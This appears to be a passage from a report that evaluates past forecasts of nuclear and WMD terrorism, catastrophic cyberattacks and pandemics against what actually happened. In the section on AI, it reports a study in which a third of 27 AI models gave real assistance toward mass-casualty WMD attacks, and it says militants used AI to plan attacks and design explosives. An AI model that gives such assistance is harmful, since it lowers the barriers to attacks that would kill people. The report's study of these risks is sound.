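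Only Garwin's forecast is close to refuted. The figures in the rows can't be multiplied together to make a stronger case, because the forecasts mostly cover the same years without such an attack.

The 51% comes from Allison's bets with colleagues. In *Nuclear Terrorism*, Allison (2018) recalls staking $51 of his money against $49 of theirs that an act of nuclear terrorism would occur by the end of 2014. He lost, and was happy to. He also restated his 2004 claim as a forecast of an attack "somewhere in the world", though the book had said America. The broader forecast was more likely to come true, but it also failed.

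Allison did not accept that his estimate had been wrong. He argued that if a coin has a 51% chance of landing heads, one tail is very little evidence against that figure, and that it would take a lifetime of quiet decades to show that his estimate was incorrect. His arithmetic is right if "show" means reaching odds of about 20 to 1, which would take five quiet decades when the rival estimate is 5%. But people can lower their confidence in a forecaster long before the odds reach 20 to 1. Allison also put the odds of an attack by the end of 2024 at "51 percent or higher", and no attack occurred, which gave people another reason to lower their confidence in him.

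The forecast Mueller mocks most covered conventional terrorism as well as WMD. In 2006 *Foreign Policy* magazine and the Center for American Progress, a think tank, asked 116 foreign policy experts how likely the United States was to suffer another attack as large as 9/11 before 2012. In *New Year Brings Good News on Terrorism* (The National Interest, 2012), Mueller reports that 70% considered such an attack likely and 9% considered it certain, which he calls a "79 percent error rate".

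The full answers make the record look less bad. The 79% consisted of 41% who answered "somewhat likely", 29% who answered "very likely" and 9% who answered "certain". Someone who meant 60% by "somewhat likely" expected a 40% chance of no attack, and can't fairly be called wrong because of one such outcome. Only the experts who answered "certain" were proved wrong. The number of experts, 116, also makes little difference, because they all forecast the same event and there was only one outcome to check them against. Still, if "very likely" meant 85%, the observer's confidence in the experts who gave that answer should have dropped from 50% to 14%.

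In December 2008, a congressional commission led by former senators Bob Graham and Jim Talent predicted that it was "more likely than not" that terrorists would use a WMD somewhere in the world by the end of 2013. This is the hardest of these forecasts to grade because the commission didn't settle what would fulfill it. In *Statement of Senator Bob Graham*, Graham counted nuclear, biological, chemical and radiological weapons, and set no minimum number of deaths. According to the Arms Control Association's *WMD Commission Issues Findings*, commission member Henry Sokolski objected that the prediction rested on a government estimate under which the attack might be "a single letter bomb that might kill one or several people".

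Something close to that happened in April 2013, when a man in Mississippi mailed letters containing the poison ricin to President Barack Obama and a senator. Nobody died. By a lenient standard the prediction came true, though hardly anyone who read the headlines in 2008 had a few poisoned letters in mind. If the forecast required mass deaths, it failed, and the commission did about as well as Perry.

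The commissioners also never explained in more than 100 pages how they had reached "more likely than not", beyond having talked to many experts, as the Cato Institute's *predicting alarmism* complained. The WMD Commission (2010) repeated the forecast with the condition "Unless the world community acts decisively and with great urgency". If no attack occurs, people can credit decisive action, unless someone has defined beforehand what would count as decisive.

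### The attacks that did happen

Besides raising false alarms, experts and officials misjudged the terrorism that did occur, as three attacks between 1995 and 2001 show.

Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult with tens of thousands of followers, recruited scientists and collected hundreds of millions of dollars. In March 1995 its members released sarin in the Tokyo subway. People who feared WMD terrorism had warned of such an attack, and anyone who said that terrorists would never use a nerve agent was wrong. But the attack killed only 13 people. Bergen concludes in CTC Sentinel that even terrorists with scientific knowledge and money could not build true weapons of mass destruction. Allison's warning about nuclear terrorism by 2000 appeared six weeks after the Tokyo attack, which could be read either as the start of something worse or as evidence of how hard WMD terrorism is.

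The attacks of September 11, 2001, killed nearly 3,000 people without any WMD. The CIA had repeatedly and correctly warned that spring and summer that al-Qaeda was planning a large attack, possibly in the United States, but the attacks still surprised senior officials in the Bush administration. Bergen attributes their mistake to a preoccupation with states such as Iraq, which kept them from regarding a terrorist group as a serious threat.

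A few weeks later somebody mailed anthrax to journalists and members of Congress, killing five people. The letters included the words "Death to America", and President George W. Bush took them as evidence that foreign terrorists now had WMD. The FBI eventually concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a biological weapons researcher for the US government with access to secure laboratories. Officials had drawn the wrong lesson from the attack, and that lesson helped build support for the invasion of Iraq.

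The 2001 letters also show a problem with damage thresholds. They killed five people, which is far from a catastrophe, but Graham pointed out that the panic and the investigation cost the government and the economy billions of dollars. The letters would count as a catastrophic misuse incident if the threshold for economic damage were low enough, even though a list based only on deaths would leave them out.

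Anyone who assumed that terrorism would stay small would have failed to anticipate 9/11, but the experts who took 9/11 as their new baseline overestimated the terrorism that followed. To avoid both errors, forecasters need a way to estimate how often very large attacks happen.

### Estimating from past attacks

One way is to count smaller attacks and work out how fast they become rarer as they get deadlier. The sizes of terrorist attacks roughly follow a power law, in which each tenfold increase in deaths makes an attack rarer by the same factor. Aaron Clauset and Ryan Woodard used this pattern in *Estimating the Historical and Future Probabilities of Large Terrorist Events* (2013). For attacks that kill at least ten people, the relationship is approximately

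P(at least x deaths) = (x/10)^(−1.4)

An attack that kills at least 100 people is about 25 times rarer than one that kills at least ten. Under the formula, about one in 2,600 attacks that kill at least ten people would kill as many as the roughly 2,750 who died at the World Trade Center. About 1,000 attacks killed ten or more people in the four decades from 1968, so the expected number of 9/11-sized attacks was about 0.38. The chance of at least one was 1 − e^(−0.38), or roughly 32%.

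Other curves fit the data nearly as well but give lower probabilities to the largest attacks. Including these curves, Clauset and Woodard estimated the chance of at least one such attack over the period at 11 to 35%. The result held up when they used only data through 1998. By this estimate, 9/11 was unlikely but not an anomaly, and a statistician in 2000 could have reached the same conclusion without knowing anything about al-Qaeda.

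They also estimated that, if attacks continued at the rate of the preceding years, there was a roughly 20 to 50% chance of another attack on that scale somewhere in the world from 2012 to 2021. None occurred, which is consistent with their forecast but would also be consistent with a forecast of 2%. It is more useful to compare their forecast with that of the *Foreign Policy* experts. Most of those experts thought such an attack was likely in one country in less than six years, whereas the statistical estimate was at most about 50% for the whole world over ten years.

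A power law may be a good guide to how often terrorists kill thousands by familiar means, but it is much less helpful for predicting a nuclear attack. It is fitted to a record of bombings and shootings that contains no nuclear attacks, so applying it to a new kind of weapon means assuming that the same curve still holds. JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, concluded in *Rare Events* (2009) that nobody can validate a model of extreme events that have never occurred.

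### Alarmism and its defenders

Mueller argues that experts have repeatedly exaggerated the threat of terrorism with little consequence. He quotes Michael Sheehan, formerly a senior counterterrorism official in New York City: "if nothing happens, the exaggerators are rarely held accountable". Krepon suspects that the choice of experts matters too. He cites the political scientist Richard Betts, who observed that people interested in whether weapons will spread tend to be those already worried about it. If so, asking more specialists won't remove the bias, and their near-unanimity, which Allison relies on in *A Response to Nuclear Terrorism Skeptics*, is weaker support than it looks.

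Mueller has better evidence than the quiet years, because some of the alarms were about the present and investigators could check them without waiting for an attack. In 2002 intelligence officials told reporters that between 2,000 and 5,000 al-Qaeda operatives and supporters were in the United States. Mueller writes that within a few years the FBI had determined that these operatives practically did not exist. Mueller and Stewart (2012), in *Terrorism and Counterterrorism Since 9/11*, reviewed 50 cases of Islamist plots against the United States. Most of the plotters were amateurs. In ten years, no terrorist in the country had set off even a primitive bomb, and the attackers killed about 16 people, all with guns. Even if luck affected the outcome, a forecast of large attacks was based on a false assumption if it relied on there being thousands of trained operatives.

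The record on al-Qaeda's weapons work is more mixed. In 2003 CIA director George Tenet told senators that bin Laden had "a sophisticated biological weapons capability". According to Mueller, evidence uncovered in 2001 put the group's whole WMD budget at $2,000 to $4,000. But Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, stresses that American forces in Afghanistan found laboratories, plans for chemical agents and ties to Pakistani nuclear scientists. Al-Qaeda was serious about acquiring these weapons, but Tenet was wrong about its ability to make them.

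Mueller chose the entries in his list of failed alarms himself, so the list is subject to selection bias. Even so, a few of the predictions came true. In October 2000 Richard Clarke, a White House counterterrorism official, said that President Bill Clinton had put the chance of a chemical or biological attack in the United States within ten years at 100%. The anthrax letters arrived a year later. In 1996 the historian Walter Laqueur wrote that most terrorist groups were unlikely to use WMD in the foreseeable future but that some almost certainly would, which fairly describes what followed.

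Allison's main defense is that prevention worked. He argues that his original claim was about "the current path", which the world then left. Since 2004, he says, governments had removed all bomb-usable nuclear material from more than a dozen countries and shut down or converted more than 50 civilian reactors, and American forces had killed or captured most of al-Qaeda's leaders. Some of this is surely right. Faddis, for instance, describes a large effort in Iraq to secure chlorine and capture the men building bombs with it.

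Prevention doesn't excuse Allison's second forecast, though, because his estimate of 51% or higher for the decade to 2024 was meant to account for it. He had weighed the safeguards against the factors that raised the risk, such as North Korea's growing arsenal and the collapse of nuclear cooperation with Russia.

Allison also replies that the exact figure hardly matters, because the consequences would be devastating and the precautions cost little whether the odds are 51% or 15%. This is a good argument for the precautions, and Mueller's tally of quiet years doesn't refute it. But if 15% is enough to justify them, the argument favors giving that figure. If Allison had said 15% for both decades, the same 20 quiet years would have lowered the observer's confidence in him from 50% to only 44%, instead of to 21%. He partly concedes the point, calling the estimate a gut feeling and admitting that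 he "may have slipped from analysis to advocacy".

### Whether AI changes the picture

For most of his article for the 25th anniversary of 9/11, Bergen argues much as Mueller does. He lists cases of would-be terrorists who tried to make ricin and never used it. The Islamic State had about 30,000 fighters and at one point ruled more people than live in New York City, but it could not create an effective WMD program. It produced mustard gas, but at low concentrations. Omar Mateen, who had no training from a terrorist group, killed 49 people with guns in an Orlando nightclub in 2016, about ten times as many as Ivins killed with anthrax.

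But Bergen, unlike the skeptics, argues in CTC Sentinel that AI and synthetic biology may lower the barriers to making such weapons, which used to be very high. He cites a study by the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism, which questioned 27 AI models about WMD and found that a third gave real assistance toward a mass-casualty attack. Interviews with 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group, showed that they had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, though none of this involved WMD. Many terrorists also have the education to use such tools. In a 2006 study of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks, Bergen and a colleague found that more than half had attended university, and more than half of those had scientific or technical degrees.

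If a lack of skill held back Aum and the Islamic State, decades of small attacks are a poor guide to a world in which skill is easy to acquire, because the base rate comes from a period when it was scarce. This argument is better than most in Mueller's collection because it includes both the obstacle that stopped earlier attackers and a reason to expect that obstacle to shrink.

Bergen's reason for thinking that the alarm isn't hype this time is much weaker. He says the warnings feel real because they come from leaders of the AI industry and not from politicians. But most of Lugar's respondents were specialists too, and they still expected far too many new nuclear states. Sean Lawson, a longtime critic of technology scares, draws the opposite lesson from the same anniversary. In *The 9/11 Lesson for AI* (2026), he argues that fears of high-tech catastrophe in the late 1990s helped distract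 the United States from Islamist terrorism, and that officials are repeating the mistake with AI. Neither he nor Bergen gives a probability or a date.

They disagree in part about how much of the difficulty AI can remove. Bergen notes that making new viruses is still highly complex and requires special laboratories, and that terrorists tend to stick with methods that work. His comparison of Ivins with Mateen raises another doubt. Ivins was one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers and had a secure laboratory, and his letters killed five people. He may not have been trying to kill thousands, so the case doesn't prove that skill is of little use. But it does mean that giving every terrorist Ivins's knowledge through AI would not, by itself, give them a weapon of mass destruction.

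## Predictions of a catastrophic cyberattack before capable AI

Terrorists have used weapons of mass destruction so rarely that a panel's forecasting score can depend on one disputed case. Cyberattacks happen every day, and every few years one does more than a billion dollars in damage. They provide more evidence for checking forecasts, but much of it consists of loss estimates, and published estimates for a single attack can differ by a factor of ten or more.

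### "Cyber Pearl Harbor"

The most famous warning came from Leon Panetta, then the US secretary of defense. In *Defending the Nation from Cyber Attack* (2012), a speech to business executives in New York, he described attackers derailing trains, contaminating water supplies and shutting down the power grid across large parts of the country. He said several such attacks at once, combined with a physical attack, could amount to a "cyber Pearl Harbor" that would "cause physical destruction and the loss of life".

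Panetta gave no probability or date, so this was a warning rather than a forecast. He had already given it many times, including to Congress, as Garamone (2012) noted in *Panetta spells out DOD roles in cyberdefense*. He had some evidence, since two months earlier a virus had ruined more than 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. No cyberattack on the United States has since done what he described, but this doesn't prove him wrong because he set no deadline.

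Eight years earlier, experts had made a similar prediction with a deadline. In a fall 2004 survey by the Pew Research Center (2005) and Elon University, 66% of 1,286 respondents agreed that "at least one devastating attack" would hit the internet's infrastructure or the country's power grid within ten years. By the fall of 2014, no attack had blacked out the grid or brought down the internet. Malicious software did billions of dollars in damage during the decade, though, so the prediction could count as correct if "devastating" only meant expensive. *The Future of the Internet* (Fox, Anderson and Rainie, 2005) reports that some respondents argued instead that serious assaults would become a regular part of life, which was closer to what happened.

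### Did a major attack happen by 2025?

Pew and Elon asked a more precise question between late November 2013 and early January 2014, according to Elon University's *Networking everything magnifies vulnerabilities and dangers*. The question was whether, by 2025, a major cyberattack would have done "widespread harm" to a country's security and its ability to protect itself and its people. Widespread harm meant significant loss of life, or losses "at the levels of tens of billions of dollars". In Pew Research Center's *Cyber Attacks Likely to Increase* (2014), 61% of the 1,642 respondents said yes and 39% said no.

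The 61% is the share of respondents who said yes, not a probability. A respondent would have said yes whether they thought the chance was 55% or 99%. Respondents also chose whether to take part. Some who said yes weren't predicting such an attack. One of them, a chief executive named Dave Kissoondoyal, wrote that he "would not say" a major attack would have caused widespread harm, only that "the risks will be there". Others thought major attacks had already happened, and cited Stuxnet, a computer worm aimed at Iranian nuclear centrifuges.

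Determining whether the event occurred requires adding up the damage. Johansmeyer (2026) gathered 93 published estimates for 24 costly cyber events since 1998 in *Rewriting History* and picked the most credible figure for each event. The table shows the events since Pew asked its question. The range for WannaCry also includes an estimate of about $8 billion from the American Academy of Actuaries' *The economic impact of extreme cyber risks*.

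| Event | Published estimates | Johansmeyer's choice |
|---|---|---|
| WannaCry, 2017 | $4–8 billion | $4 billion |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $3–57 billion | $10 billion |
| MOVEit, 2023 | $1–15.8 billion | $1 billion |
| Change Healthcare, 2024 | $1.6 billion | $1.6 billion |
| CDK, 2024 | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| CrowdStrike outage, 2024 (an accident) | $1–5.4 billion | $1.7 billion |

Only NotPetya comes close to the threshold of "tens of billions" of dollars in damage. This malware first targeted Ukraine in June 2017, then spread worldwide and wrecked computers at companies such as Merck and Maersk. The usual damage estimate of $10 billion comes from the White House. That is half the threshold if "tens of billions" means at least $20 billion.

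The $57 billion estimate would easily exceed the threshold. Johansmeyer traces it to *Systemic Cyber Risk and Aggregate Impacts* (Welburn and Strong, 2021), which also gives a low estimate of $3 billion, and he rejects both estimates as outliers. Six large companies reported losses totaling about $2.3 billion, according to *Cyber Insurance and Systemic Market Risk*. Even the $10 billion figure can therefore be right only if all the other victims together lost more than three times as much as those six.

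Pew's question also required harm to a nation, and NotPetya hit at least 65 countries. The Loop's *NotPetya, Ukraine, and the limits of economic impact from cyber attacks* puts the damage in Ukraine at $560 million, far below the threshold, based on an estimate that the attack cost up to 0.5% of the country's GDP. The same share of American GDP in 2017 would have been nearly $100 billion, so a fixed dollar threshold can miss an attack that seriously harms a small economy.

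None of these attacks is known to have killed large numbers of people, so the prediction did not come true. If the experts' answer were treated as a 61% forecast, its Brier score would be 0.37, worse than the 0.25 for a 50% forecast.

Earlier attacks had made "yes" look reasonable. By Johansmeyer's figures, the computer worms SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004) had caused $37 billion and $38 billion in damage, both above $20 billion, before Pew asked. Two such attacks in the 16 years from 1998 through 2013 is a base rate of one every eight years, which implies a 77% chance of another within 11 years. But nine years had passed since the second one. Both damage estimates also rely heavily on Mi2g, a security firm that critics accused of spreading fear, and if it exaggerated enough, no attack had reached the $20 billion threshold.

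### Damage without a defining event

The cost of a cyberattack can remain in dispute for years, which makes a forecast harder to settle than one about a nuclear explosion in a city, where the outcome would be clear within hours. Even one researcher's estimates can vary. In a 2025 interview with War on the Rocks, Johansmeyer put the combined cost of the last four events in the table at $8 to 10 billion. In *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, he put the cost of four recent events at $5.7 billion, and the figures he chose in 2026 add up to $5.3 billion. He also admits that an $8 billion estimate for NotPetya began as an off-the-cuff remark he made at a conference. Losses can also keep growing. According to Verisk, an insurance data company, NotPetya at first looked fairly harmless to insurers.

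Finding out who was responsible also takes time. The White House did not publicly blame the Russian military for NotPetya until February 2018, eight months after the attack. Nobody can grade a forecast of an attack by terrorists or a government until investigators identify the attacker, and Russia's use of semi-independent hackers makes identification harder.

Many smaller attacks can add up to a large loss even if no single attack meets the criteria. The five deliberate attacks in the table cost about $22 billion in 2025 dollars, so their total just reaches the threshold, although none of them did individually. Johansmeyer's list also leaves out attacks that cost less than $800 million or had only one victim. Jeremy Epstein, a computer scientist at the research institute SRI International, came closest to describing this in Pew's 2014 report. He expected damage in the billions that people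 would accept as "just another cost" because it "ramps up slowly". Someone could therefore have been right to worry about the total harm from hacking and still have been wrong about Pew's question.

### The cyberwar that analysts expected in Ukraine

As Russian troops gathered on Ukraine's border in early 2022, many analysts predicted a devastating cyber campaign. These predictions came from individuals rather than a survey. The War on the Rocks article *There Is No Cyber 'Shock and Awe'* quotes Jason Healey, a former White House cyber official, who thought that if Russia invaded, its "opening salvo" would probably be a cyberattack. William Courtney and Peter Wilson of the research organization RAND warned of cyberattacks massive enough to create "shock and awe causing Ukraine's defenses or will to fight to collapse".

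The US federal cybersecurity agency feared that the damage would spread worldwide, as it had with NotPetya and WannaCry, according to the Atlantic Council's *Confronting Russia's Cyber Power* (2025). In a January 2022 memo, quoted in The CyberWire's *Deterrence and retaliation in Russia's hybrid war against Ukraine*, the Department of Homeland Security judged that Russia "would consider" a cyberattack on the United States if a Western response to an invasion of Ukraine threatened Russia's long-term security. That forecast is almost impossible to prove wrong, since Russia could consider an attack and decide against it.

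The analysts had given no date, but their forecasts could be tested once the invasion began on February 24. Healey was right, since data-wiping malware was circulating on Ukrainian government computers hours beforehand, according to Scientific American's *Where Is Russia's Cyberwar?* (2022). The collapse that Courtney and Wilson feared did not happen. In April, Clint Watts of the Foreign Policy Research Institute said in Business Insider's *Russia's cyberattacks in Ukraine have been tame so far* that the result was "less than what I think everybody predicted". Lennart Maschmeyer and Nadiya Kostyuk were exceptions. Their *War on the Rocks* article, written 16 days before the invasion, argued that there would be no cyber shock and awe.

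By December 2022, Russia's cyber operations had apparently had little military impact, according to *Russia’s Wartime Cyber Operations in Ukraine* (Bateman, 2022). But experts still disagreed about how to grade the predictions. *Assessing Russian Cyber and Information Warfare in Ukraine* (Kerr, 2023) found that some described the world's first full-scale cyberwar and others a "dog that didn't bark". Kerr explains that the first group mostly counted attacks, while the second looked at their effect on the war. Both groups can be right, because Russia attacked constantly but gained little from it.

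### What 93% of cyber leaders said

Executives remained worried after the cyberwar fell short of predictions. For its *Global Cybersecurity Outlook 2023*, the World Economic Forum asked how likely it was that geopolitical instability would lead to "a far-reaching, catastrophic cyber event in the next two years". The survey had 117 responses from 32 countries. Among cybersecurity leaders, 93% chose "moderately likely" or "very likely", as did 86% of business leaders.

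Respondents could choose only "very likely", "moderately likely" or "not very likely". An executive who put the chance at 25% might well have chosen "moderately likely", and fewer than half of either group chose "very likely". The World Economic Forum's *Geopolitical Instability Raises Threat of ‘Catastrophic Cyberattack in Next Two Years’* (2023), the press release for the survey, dropped the word "moderately" and said that 93% of experts believed a catastrophic attack was likely. It also changed "event" to "attack" in its headline, and said that the findings drew on more than 300 experts, including workshop and interview participants.

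In the two years, which ended around January 2025, criminals carried out the MOVEit, Change Healthcare and CDK attacks for money, and a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed millions of computers. The CrowdStrike outage was a far-reaching event, but geopolitical instability didn't cause it. The question set no threshold for "catastrophic", so someone defending the prediction could argue that the three attacks qualified, but by any ordinary meaning of the word, the predicted event did not happen.

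The 7% of cyber leaders and 14% of business leaders who chose "not very likely" therefore look most accurate. The survey had so few responses that the difference between the groups amounts to a handful of people, which is weak evidence that specialists were more alarmist. The Metaculus question on cyberattacks using language models, which resolved "No", produced probabilities that can be scored properly, but neither this survey nor Pew's did.

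### How insurers estimate the worst case

Insurers have to estimate the size of extreme losses because they must hold enough money to pay for them. They often describe such a loss by its return period. A 1-in-200-year loss, for example, has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in any given year. Cyber insurers have only a few decades of data from which to estimate a loss that rare.

Johansmeyer's list shows how little can be concluded from that record. Five of the 24 events cost more than $20 billion in 2025 dollars, a rate of 19% a year over the 27 years from 1998 through 2024. But all five came between 2000 and 2004. The next 20 years without one are consistent with an annual probability close to zero, but a gap that long would still have a 5% chance of occurring if the annual probability were 14%. An insurer estimating the chance of a $200 billion loss has even less evidence, because the costliest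 event on the list, SoBig, cost $73 billion.

Insurers therefore also use scenarios. In one from 2019, called Bashe, ransomware spreads around the world and causes almost $200 billion in losses, according to Security Boulevard (2019). The insurance market Lloyd's of London commissioned two others that Johansmeyer describes. In the first, from 2015, a cyberattack blacks out the northeastern United States and costs between $243 billion and more than $1 trillion. In the second, from 2023, an attack on the financial system costs the world $3.5 trillion over five years, almost ten times the combined cost of all 24 events on his list. These figures help insurers check whether they could survive such events, but they are not forecasts, because they don't indicate how likely the events are.

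The scenarios are so large because one cause can hit many customers at once, which insurers call accumulation. Unlike a hurricane, a flaw in widely used software can stop work in Florida and Germany at the same time. Inga Beale, then head of Lloyd's, said in BetaNews' *How large would the financial losses get* that accumulation was very difficult to estimate because cyber risk is virtual.

The CrowdStrike outage, caused by one company's mistake, showed that widely shared software can fail in many places at once without an attack. Johansmeyer estimates that it did more damage than any of the three deliberate attacks from 2023 and 2024. An attacker could try to do worse by choosing the most harmful moment and making the computers harder to repair. Still, even the highest estimate for the outage, $5.4 billion, is only about a quarter of $20 billion, so a failure that ends within days may not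 cost enough to be a catastrophe.

### Why the catastrophe didn't come

Skeptics think the predictions misjudged what cyberattacks can do. The political scientist Thomas Rid, whose case Johansmeyer summarizes, argued in 2012 that cyberwar would not take place, because hacking doesn't fit the classic idea of war as organized violence for political ends. His argument is partly about the definition of "war". An attack could cost $50 billion and meet the criteria in Pew's question without being an act of war.

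The skeptics' practical arguments are stronger. Max Smeets points out that cyberweapons quickly lose their power to do harm, whereas a rifle from the 1950s can still kill. Johansmeyer (2025) found in *Lights Out* that the blackouts hackers have caused so far were milder and easier to fix than people had feared. He also calculated in *War on the Rocks* that natural disasters cost nearly 14 times as much as major cyber events from 1998 to 2021. That comparison supports Sean Lawson's complaint that fears of high-tech catastrophe distract governments from more likely dangers.

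*Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, by James Lewis of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes a prediction that has failed repeatedly. Every year for over a decade, Lewis writes, people have predicted that non-government groups would acquire the most destructive cyber capabilities within two or three years. Unlike Panetta's warning, this prediction has a deadline.

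The usual reply is that defense and deterrence prevented the catastrophe. Many of the Pew respondents who said no had predicted this, expecting steady security fixes and fear of retaliation to limit the damage, so the explanation wasn't just made up afterward. But the Cybersecurity Act of 2012, which Panetta urged Congress to pass, can't have helped, because the Senate blocked it a month after his request.

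Ukraine helps separate the two explanations. Russia was already waging a full-scale war there, so fear of Ukrainian retaliation can hardly have held it back, yet its cyberattacks achieved little. In CSIS's *Cyber War and Ukraine*, Lewis mainly credits better-than-expected defenses, and notes that Ukraine had been learning from Russian attacks since 2014 and had help from other countries and companies. Deterrence better explains why Russia didn't launch a destructive cyber campaign against the United States. Lewis argues that governments capable of such a campaign are unsure whether they could stay hidden and don't want to risk massive retaliation.

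Russia also made mistakes that another attacker might avoid. Chatham House cites Google's finding that the Russians expected a short war and wasted the access to Ukrainian networks they had spent months gaining. If poor planning explains much of the result, the war is weaker evidence about the next cyber campaign than the skeptics suggest.

Threats of military retaliation do less to deter criminals, but Lewis thinks that most criminals lack the skill for a catastrophic attack and that the few who might have it see little money in one. Better tools, including AI, could make up for the lack of skill but would not by themselves make such an attack profitable.

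## Predictions of pandemics and deliberate outbreaks

Unlike nuclear terrorism or a crippling cyberattack, pandemics happen every few decades without anyone intending them, so forecasters have a base rate. But people often confuse three predictions: that a pandemic will happen at some point, that it will happen by a certain date or kill a certain number of people, and that somebody will start one on purpose. Experts were right that a pandemic would happen, but their forecasts of dates, death tolls and deliberate attacks have been much less accurate.

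### Warnings that a pandemic would come

In September 2019, about three months before the first known COVID-19 cases, a panel convened by the World Health Organization and the World Bank warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. In a 2020 foreword for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, its head, Ernest Moniz, wrote that health and security officials had been warning of such an event for years. Few governments had prepared. Later that year, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center blamed policymakers and analysts who had thought a devastating pandemic "very unlikely".

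The base rate supported the warnings. In the 103 years from 1918 through 2020, the world had four influenza pandemics (1918, 1957, 1968 and 2009) and COVID-19, which implies a chance of about 5% a year, or 40% a decade.

Marani and colleagues (2021), in *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics*, studied four centuries of epidemics and found that, like terrorist attacks, they become rarer only slowly as they get larger. They put the chance of an epidemic as intense as the 1918 influenza at between 0.3% and 1.9% a year, depending on the period. They also estimated that the yearly probability of extreme epidemics could increase up to threefold in the coming decades, as environmental change brings people into contact with more animal diseases.

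Forecasters in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) considered a similar threshold, a pathogen that kills more than 1% of humanity within five years. That is about 80 million people today, well above the death toll of COVID-19. Williams reports in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* that the teams most often used a historical rate of 0.3 to 0.35% a year, which implies a 20 to 24% chance by 2100. Yet for non-engineered pathogens, the median superforecaster gave only 3.63% and the median biorisk expert 8.14%.

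Those medians are about a seventh and a third of the historical rate. To explain the lower rates, the forecasters mostly cited modern medicine, faster vaccines and better public health, though some noted that travel spreads disease faster and that aging populations are more vulnerable. No pathogen has passed the threshold since 1918, but there was a 70 to 73% chance of that even at the historical rate, so the record doesn't show how large the reduction should be.

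### Forecasts of when, and how many deaths

In September 2005, as H5N1 bird flu spread through Asian poultry, David Nabarro, the United Nations official coordinating the response, said that an influenza pandemic could kill 5 million to 150 million people. The WHO quickly distanced itself and gave a range of 2 to 7.4 million. H5N1 has killed roughly 500 people since 2003. Both ranges described what would happen if a pandemic started, so the low toll doesn't refute them, because the virus did not begin spreading easily between people. But anyone who read the figures as a prediction for the next few years would have greatly overestimated the deaths.

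A pandemic did start less than four years later, but with a different virus and in a different part of the world. The virus came from pigs, and doctors first detected it in North America. In July 2009, British officials planned for a "reasonable worst case" of 65,000 deaths in the country, but an official review by Deirdre Hine later counted 457. President Obama's science advisers described a plausible scenario of 30,000 to 90,000 American deaths, but the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) eventually estimated about 12,500.

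A worst-case figure should usually turn out too high, and Hine judged that Britain's response, which cost about £1.2 billion, was proportionate. But neither government's advisers gave a probability for their scenario, so nobody can tell whether their numbers were reasonable at the time.

Forecasts of the 2014 Ebola epidemic in West Africa also tended to be too high. *How well did experts and laypeople forecast the size of the COVID-19 pandemic?* (Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter, 2021) cites a review in which only 37% of published predictions came within 50% of the actual number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case predictions were still too pessimistic.

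For COVID-19, the errors were in the opposite direction. Recchia and colleagues surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the British public in April 2020, almost all of them between April 7 and 12. Each person gave a best guess for four quantities at the end of the year, and a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the answer. The table gives each group's median guess, followed by the share of people whose range contained the outcome.

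| | Outcome | Experts | Most numerate quarter of the public | Whole public sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK deaths | 75,346 | 30,000 (36%) | 25,000 (16%) | 20,000 (10%) |
| UK infections | 6.4 million | 4 million (40%) | 800,000 (12%) | 250,000 (8%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 4.55 | 10 (42%) | 30 (10%) | 50 (10%) |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 11.8 | 9.5 (57%) | 30 (27%) | 40 (20%) |

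If the experts had been well calibrated, about three of each expert's four ranges (75%) would have contained the outcome. On average, only 1.8 did. The public did far worse, expecting the disease to be much deadlier than it was but to infect far fewer people. *Predicting the COVID-19 Pandemic*, which surveyed Britons in March 2020, likewise found that healthcare workers underestimated the pandemic, though less than other people did.

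The researchers recruited the experts in the April survey through social media. The group included 65 statisticians and 44 mathematical modelers, but only 19 epidemiologists and one virologist. The survey asked for a best guess first, which may have made the experts' ranges too narrow. The four questions are not independent tests, because the researchers calculated the number of infections from deaths and the estimated fatality rate.

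In *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, McAndrew and Reich (2022) surveyed a more specialized group, American infectious disease modelers. They ran 13 weekly surveys from February to May 2020, with 41 participants in all and about 19 in a typical week. They averaged the experts' probabilities into a single forecast, known as a linear pool.

In mid-March, when fewer than 100 Americans had died of COVID-19, the pooled forecast gave a 66% chance of more than 100,000 deaths by the end of the year and about a 46% chance of more than 250,000. The count reached 336,802. All five pooled forecasts of annual deaths had median estimates that were too low, from about 150,000 to a little over 250,000. Their ranges all contained the outcome, but they were very wide. The March 16 range started at 6,000 deaths, and the March 30 range went up to 1.7 million. Still,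 these ranges were more useful than the precise prediction from a model that the federal government used in late March, which was 81,000 deaths and an end to the outbreak by early August.

The same modelers forecast the number of confirmed cases at the end of each week. In the first four surveys, the pooled median was too low by an average of 51%. It was off by an average of 2.5% in the other nine, which came after the modelers began getting weekly feedback and the growth in cases had slowed.

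The two studies seem to disagree about whether these weekly forecasts were overconfident. McAndrew and Reich report that their 90% ranges contained the outcome in all 13 weeks, and suggest the ranges may have been too wide. Recchia and colleagues point to 80% ranges from the survey of March 16 and 17 that were far too low. The upper limits were 24,180 cases for March 22, when the actual count was 33,404, and 81,500 for March 29, when it was 139,061.

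Both can be right, because a 90% range is wider than an 80% range, and a few very worried experts can greatly raise the upper end of a pooled forecast. The count on March 29 was above the highest estimate given by each of 15 of the 18 modelers, so most of them were individually overconfident even if the pooled forecast was not. The pooled ranges contained the outcome all 13 times, but this is weak evidence that they were too wide, since calibrated 90% ranges would do so a quarter of the time if the weeks were independent.

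Amateurs did not clearly do better than modelers. In early May 2020, the modelers' median forecast was 256,000 American deaths from COVID-19 by the end of the year, and the median on Metaculus was 197,000. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time* reviews three studies that compared people with mathematical models on influenza or COVID-19. People tended to beat the models at predicting cases, but in both COVID-19 studies, a combination of models beat people at predicting deaths.

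In 2024, H5N1 bird flu began spreading among American dairy cattle. That June, Robert Redfield, a former director of the CDC, said a bird flu pandemic was a question of when, not if, but gave no date. When the CDC ended its emergency response in July 2025, it had counted 70 human cases and one death in the United States and found no spread from person to person.

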